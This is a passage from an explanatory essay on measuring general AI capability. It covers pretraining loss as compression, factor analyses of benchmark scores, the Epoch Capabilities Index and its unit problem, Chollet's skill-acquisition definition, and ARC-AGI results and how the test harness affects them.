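Even on a perfect ratio scale, doubling the ability would far more than double the searching power. Going from 70 to 140 bits multiplies the number of steps in a blind search by 2<sup>70</sup>. The logarithm makes the numbers manageable, but calling one model "twice as powerful" would mislead anyone who didn't know the scale was logarithmic.

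The choice of reference machine affects the ranking of models less than it affects the Kt values of questions. The three machines ranked the twelve tested models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.99, but the correlation between Kt and success weakened to −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 with Qwen3-8B. A machine's Kt values also seem to be biased in its own favour. On 28 questions that both 14-billion-parameter machines certified, each machine's values predicted its own successes better than the other machine's values did. Hernández-Orallo therefore leaves the reference machines out of the ranking.

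### Sequences are a narrow test of power

Every question in C-test ONE is a sequence in English, and most draw on Western culture. Stockfish can't take the test, although it is an extremely strong optimiser at chess. A model that finds hidden rules well might still be bad at planning or at recovering from mistakes, and the test would not show it. Hernández-Orallo regards sequences as a first step and suggests small games next, with Kt measuring the complexity of a good strategy instead of the game itself.

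SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, also uses sequences of increasing complexity but avoids cultural knowledge. According to Hernández-Orallo, a competitor, it has a fixed set of mostly binary strings and doesn't check for rival patterns. Binary strings are fairer to a system that has never read English, and they remove the advantage of having memorised a list. But a fixed set can leak into training data, while C-test ONE can generate new questions on demand. Without a check for rival patterns, an examinee can also lose marks for a continuation as reasonable as the intended one.

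SuperARC's main finding, according to Hernández-Orallo, is that language models asked for the program that generated a sequence mostly return one that just prints it. This suggests that the models failed to find the pattern, but it is weak evidence if the sequences are short. In an ordinary programming language, `print("010101")` is shorter than a loop that produces the same six digits, so printing a short sequence may be the best way to compress it.

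### Compression as a measure of ability

Researchers can also measure a system's ability directly by how well it compresses ordinary text, instead of how well it solves puzzles. Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens of a text. An efficient code based on those predictions would store the tokens in 1, 2 and 3 bits, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it better.

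The average, 2 bits per token here, is the model's loss. Perplexity converts that loss into a number of equally likely options, in this case 2², or 4. Pretraining loss is the loss of a base model, which has completed only the pretraining stage.

Predicting text well requires many abilities. To predict what follows "37 × 46 =", for example, a model has to multiply. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) reported that, across about thirty openly available models, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed unseen text. The study predates the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

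*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) revived the idea for frontier models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. He proposes comparing developers' models by perplexity and publishes OpenAI's figures as a first step.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed those figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

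The break may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than a lasting change in the pace of progress. gw (2026) pointed out in a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the curve bends at a model, known as Spud, that combined two years of research. If so, the company was catching up. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but this explanation fits the timing well and makes it risky to extend the steep part of the line.

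A sevenfold faster fall in loss is also hard to translate into ability, because loss weights each skill by how often it affects the next token. If one token in a million depends on multiplication, a model that raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.001 to 1 lowers its average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token. A small gain in predicting punctuation can therefore reduce loss more than a large gain in a rare skill.

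Even a perfect predictor would get some of any text wrong, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Equal falls in loss need not be equal gains in ability, and a model with half the loss of another isn't twice as able. Loss also depends on the text being predicted. A model might improve greatly at predicting OpenAI's code and hardly at all at predicting legal contracts, which is a version of the reference-machine problem.

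### What pretraining loss leaves out

A base model's loss can't reflect anything the model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, responded to Pachocki with the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

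According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo considers perplexity a good proxy for the capabilities of early language models, but unfit for measuring general capability now that later training and reasoning contribute so much.

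The trends also differ. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly for most of that time. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, computing power per answer and reasoning length at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. An index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

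In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with a break in OpenAI's loss but none in the ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesised in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If they are right, the base model with the lower loss may not perform better than another once both can write thousands of tokens before answering.

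## Do scores across many benchmarks reveal one general ability?

A single score such as the ECI makes sense only if models that do well on some benchmarks also tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that one general ability, which he called *g*, explained the correlations.

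### From correlations to a factor

Suppose a large number of models take four tests, and their scores correlate as follows:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables that would produce such a table. With a single variable, the model is

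$$\text{score}_j=\lambda_j\,g+e_j$$

where every score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The general factor is *g*, and *λ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the loading of test *j*, meaning how strongly the test reflects the factor. The remainder, *e*<sub>*j*</sub>, is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

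Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce the whole table. Mathematics and coding, for example, correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that comes from the factor, which is 81% for mathematics, 36% for general knowledge and 57.5% on average.

One factor doesn't fit every table of positive correlations. It fits this one because the correlation between mathematics and coding times the correlation between the other two tests is 0.30, and the other two ways of pairing the tests give the same product. If mathematics and coding correlated at 0.85 instead, the products would differ, and the model would need another factor for whatever those two tests share.

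Some researchers use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It includes variance specific to each test as well as variance the tests share, so it gives higher percentages. The first component captures 67% of the variance in this table, but it would capture 25% even with four unrelated tests. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

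### A cause or a summary?

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 25 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis of these scores would produce a strong general factor, even though the example contains no general ability.

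The figure of 0.5 is realistic, since human cognitive tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Later theories also explain such correlations without a single cause. One proposes that skills start out separate but help one another to develop.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the well-established correlation between scores on different tests from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Researchers who gave people different sets of tests independently obtained general factors that correlated above 0.95, and the general factor predicts results at school and work. Both findings could also hold if the factor only summarised many overlapping skills.

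The two explanations make different predictions about optimisation power. If one ability causes all the scores, a model with more of it should also do better on tasks nobody has tested. On Thomson's account, it will do better only if the new tasks use the skills the old tests used.

### How much language models' scores have in common

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in results that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had published by March 2024. Many of the 3,862 models were near-duplicates. Removing these, partly by comparing names and sizes, left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

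Based on a standard theory of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac had expected to find separate abilities below the general factor for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. The data supported only one such ability, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it was intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

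Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to researchers testing different sets of AI systems.

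Krakauer's sample was far smaller but covered several years. The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
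| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, which raised every score together, and later began to specialise. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish the fall to 64%. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks, which destroys any real relation between the scores, the first component still exceeded 64% about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance can easily produce a component that large.

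The fall from 92% to 77% on the five-benchmark set between the two middle periods is more credible, though each figure comes from just seven models. Krakauer agrees that the evidence for a second factor is only suggestive.

After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor, with trade-offs between areas. But removing the component itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one must be offset by low scores on others. For five tests with equal weights and equally variable leftover scores, the average correlation has to be −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

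Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. The calculation doesn't determine which pairs stay positive, so these pairings are better evidence of narrower abilities than the negative average correlation is.

### Time, size and the choice of tests

Progress over time can create a general factor from unrelated skills. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models from the same year, but developers work on both. The average score on each skill's test is 40 in one year and 60 a few years later, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two years, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8.

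Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Across 15 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks of different types correlated at 0.68, only slightly lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests. However, some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose and measured how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance among the 19 models, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so time explains part of the factor but not most of it. The models in Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample were also mostly recent, with a median age of 147 days.

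Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that general factors in language models are largely proxies for parameter count. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation across 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in human tests.

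It is also not obvious that researchers should remove the effect of size. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is one of the causes of general ability, as years of schooling may be for people. Kearns partly accepts this and builds a model in which size influences abilities, which in turn produce the scores.

The number of large factors can depend on the scale a researcher uses for the scores. When Kearns analysed the raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he first converted the percentages to log-odds, as item response theory does, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The conversion split the dominant factor whether or not the analysis included size.

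Shared training data is a third possible source of the correlations. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from that text may do better on history, law and programming questions because it knows more about each subject. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at and try to improve on all of them. Either process would produce correlated scores even if the model had no general ability.

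Finally, the factor depends on which tests and systems researchers include. In Krakauer's data, scores on the coding test HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Adding MMLU-Pro to the analysis more than halved the weight of coding in the first component, although only nine models had scores on all six tests. None of these studies includes the chess engine Stockfish, which would score zero on every language benchmark. The general factor would be much weaker across a mix of chess engines, image classifiers and language models than across language models alone.

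### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI takes a single ability as its starting assumption. Its founding paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), models the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. This is the two-parameter item response model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

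Ho and colleagues estimated the ability of GPT-4 at 1.60 and of GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder one with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, it predicts 3% and 65%, which makes the same gap in ability much easier to see.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models whose results overlap with both. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer scores because such models did little to connect the benchmarks.

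The fit can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20-point gap between them is set by definition.

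Ho and colleagues tested the scale against METR's time horizon. They used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the line on the rest. Ability predicted the log horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variation. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median *R*² was 0.62. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

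This is good evidence of convergent validity. Progress over time inflates the 0.85, since newer models have both higher abilities and longer horizons, but it should inflate the figures for single benchmarks too. Combining benchmarks also averages out errors in each, so the index could predict better than a typical benchmark even if no general ability existed. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the result doesn't show that the index measures ability in other areas.

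### "Claudiness"

The formula's errors show where a single ability is not enough to predict a model's scores. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark and captured about half the variance. The second gave positive weight to tests of agents that operate a computer or do office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, so the post named it "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

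The Claudiness component was only slightly larger than the components in random data. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to strengthen existing patterns. But the component fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and the analysis did not use information about which company made each model.

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced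 mathematics.

This is the same dispute that Spearman and Thomson had, but with AI an experiment could help settle it. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general component. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a test because they don't know what developers have trained for.

### Four abilities instead of one

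The idea that benchmark scores reflect a single ability is much harder to defend when people are compared with models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. If both tests measured a single ability, any person or model that did well on the harder test would also do well on the easier one.

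In September 2026, researchers published a version of the ECI with four abilities. It replaces the single difference in the formula with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+a_3\theta_3+a_4\theta_4-d\big)$$

Each *θ* is one of the test-taker's abilities, each *a* is the weight of that ability on the benchmark, and *d* is the difficulty. The full version also allows for guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers fitted nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. They then named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

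| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are abstract or visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and questions on hazardous chemistry and biology |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

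The best AI models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below the experts in fluid intelligence, a difference that a single score could not show. The four-ability statistical model also predicted withheld scores much better than a one-ability model did.

The choice of these particular four abilities is less secure. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six for each test-taker, and very different sets of abilities fitted those scores equally well. When the researchers ran the fit repeatedly, it settled on two different sets. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, but the runs still disagreed. The runs agreed only when the researchers also assumed that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. With three abilities instead of four, the runs disagreed even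 with both assumptions.

Some disagreement remained in the final version, where four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities than the other six did. Scores for 18 older or smaller models also differed between the two sets of runs. The best models had passed the average person in fluid intelligence only in the set of six.

The fourth ability may mostly reflect the age of the tests rather than a real ability, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on models released after mid-2024. The contrast between puzzles and scientific knowledge is better supported, because it is visible in the raw scores without any statistical model. But it depends on having people in the data, so a scale that only compares language models may need fewer abilities.

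### Does capability have a unit?

The ECI might rank models correctly but misrepresent the size of the gaps between them. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the equal steps come from the formula rather than from the models.

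The S-shaped curve *σ* converts scores into units of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, as does going from 73% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with ability between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues tried such a line and that it fitted the data as well as the curve did, with an *R*² of 0.868 against 0.864. We therefore can't tell from the data which gains in score represent equal gains in ability.

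Changing the curve would mostly affect small gaps. Lewis notes that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so other reasonable curves would give similar overall results. The comparison with time horizons is more troubling because steady progress on the index means exponential growth in time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

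Treating hours as the true unit leads to the odd conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Points on the ECI can also give odd results. On the paper's original scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though most people thought GPT-4 was the bigger advance.

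Lewis also points out that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes that are, on average, about one and a half times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 might therefore come partly from a change in the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may be better at distinguishing between models that did improve faster.

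A better statistical model would solve only part of the problem. If every benchmark had the same slope, each step in ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark, as a step in Elo rating does against every opponent. That would be a proper unit, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which is only evidence of an ability such as being good at mathematics. Elo ratings largely avoid this problem because being good at chess more or less means winning games.

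*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends following concrete milestones instead of an overall number. Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad option, because people already care about wages and employment for their own sake. He also has some hope for a real unit of capability, like those for temperature. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently. Physicists eventually found a theory of heat that defined equal steps of temperature, but there is no such theory of capability yet.

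The objection seems right about the sizes of gaps, and therefore about claims that progress is speeding up or that one model is much more powerful than another. It has little effect on rankings, because if one model beats another on most of a varied set of benchmarks, stretching the scale won't reverse their order.

### When tests of different abilities agree

If models had several distinct abilities and benchmarks measured them well, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a knowledge test. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to test capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation), and the other 39 were meant to test aspects of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. Desai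 and colleagues set aside eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems.

Apart from summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Desai and colleagues found a similar result in the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether withheld answers were correct, first using a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by how often a correct answer received a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities raised that figure by only about one percentage point.

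The method can detect separate abilities when they exist. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by about six points. The main findings also held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so progress over time is unlikely to explain them fully.

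A real general ability would produce this result even if every test were good. Suppose every reasoning and knowledge test loads 0.9 on a general ability and 0.3 on the particular ability it tests, either reasoning or knowledge. Two reasoning tests would then correlate at 0.90 (0.81 + 0.09), and a reasoning test would correlate with a knowledge test at 0.81. The particular abilities exist and the tests measure them, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.81 is small enough to miss with 53 models, many of which come from the same families. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out such a dominant general ability.

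Poor tests would also produce correlated scores. If models can answer many "reasoning" questions from memory, the reasoning test is partly a knowledge test, and its scores will correlate with those on knowledge tests however the models' abilities are structured. Scores on unrelated tests can also correlate because the tests are scored in the same way. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, some compare an answer with a key, and others have a language model judge free-form replies. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as being meant to test the same thing.

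A benchmark can measure something other than what it was designed to measure. BBQ is meant to test for social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

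Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark's scores and examining the correlations that remain. If reasoning tests still correlated with one another but not with knowledge tests, that would be evidence of a specific reasoning ability in addition to the general one. If tests with the same scoring format correlated instead, the remaining correlations would more likely come from how the tests were designed. Neither result would show whether the general component was a single ability or a collection of skills that developers had improved together. Finding that out would require an experiment, such as training a model only on mathematics and checking whether it also got better at planning or writing software.

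## Does success on unfamiliar tasks reveal general power?

Transfer is success on tasks unlike those a system was trained on, such as planning for a model trained only on mathematics. The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known case for basing a measure of intelligence on transfer, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or hand-written rules. A high score therefore reflects the data and rules it was given as well as its ability. Chollet concluded that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

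### Equal skill, unequal practice

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

$$I=\operatorname*{average}_{T}\left[\theta_T\,\frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

For each task *T*, *θ* is the level of skill the system reaches. *P* is priors, the share of the information in a good solution that the system had at the start. *E* is experience, the relevant information the system receives in training, relative to the total information in a good solution. Repeated information counts only if the system failed to absorb it before, so a slow learner accumulates more experience. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that comes from neither the system's starting state nor the best solution to its training tasks. The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over different courses of training.

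Suppose a good strategy for a new card game takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, practise on the same hands and reach a skill of 0.8, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. System A needs 300 bits of relevant information to reach that skill. System B misses most of the useful information in the hands and needs 4,800. A scores 0.8 × 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, and B scores 0.8 × 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8) = 0.08. If A's developers had instead written the whole strategy into it, its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be zero, however well it played.

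Once they have finished practising, A and B are equally powerful at this game, but A will recover its skill sooner if the game changes. Skill-acquisition efficiency therefore measures capacity per unit of experience, and it is relevant to general optimisation power to the extent that a system will face tasks it hasn't practised. It also requires choosing which tasks to average over. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people, so his definition still has the problem of weighting.

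For a model trained on much of the internet, an examiner can measure only *θ*. The other terms depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Even a rough estimate would require the training data, which developers rarely publish, and a way to tell which of its trillions of words are relevant to a card game. It is also unclear whether to count that training as prior knowledge or experience, and the choice changes the score. Priors can't exceed 1, because they are a share of the solution, while experience has no upper limit. If B had done all its practice before the test and that practice counted as prior knowledge, the denominator of its score would fall from 5 to at most 1.

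### The g-index

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to turn the definition into a number a computer could calculate. They give the system a task in English, such as searching the web for a phrase and saving the results to a file, and it has to write a program to do it. Each program is a diagram of ready-made blocks joined by arrows. A scoring function compares the system's diagram with a reference solution, without running either.

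The same comparison also gives the generalisation difficulty. The further a task's reference program is from the nearest programs in the training set, the newer the task is to the system. For example, the program for saving search results is similar to the one for finding and playing an online video, because both open a browser and run a search, but it has little in common with the program for steering a drone. The g-index combines this distance with the system's performance and the amount of training it needed.

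Making the score computable narrows the test. A correct program that differs from the reference loses marks, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues limit this by restricting the blocks until each task has one obvious solution. That restriction also makes loops and other advanced constructions difficult, so the tasks stay simple. The test also measures a task's distance only from its own training set, so a task that counts as new may be close to something a model has already seen in other text.

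### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules draw only on basic notions of objects and geometry, which are meant to be common to all test-takers. The design is intended to control the terms in the definition that nobody can measure, by keeping the necessary priors small, limiting experience to a few examples and keeping generalisation difficulty high.

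The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds over one of these puzzles. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest. A first contest in 2020 drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test. Models trained only to predict text did badly and still do. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by November 2026 the best scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5%.

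ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry that year scored 24%, using $0.20 of computing per puzzle. The winning team had trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

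Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, caught up in the same year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, the best with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-weight model each wrote and tested programs for the transformation, and another stage inspected and revised their answers. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. Much of that score therefore measures Frieder's engineering, the kind of skill supplied by developers that Chollet wanted to exclude.

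ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so the number of actions is a practical substitute for *E*, though only for experience gained inside the game.

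The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to finish it.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. On 2 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

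### The harness and the bill

That last figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter but at most 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none".

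| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |

The harness also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves, and its settings aren't specific to these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the low scores could be misleading. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained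 reasoning and compressed conversations.

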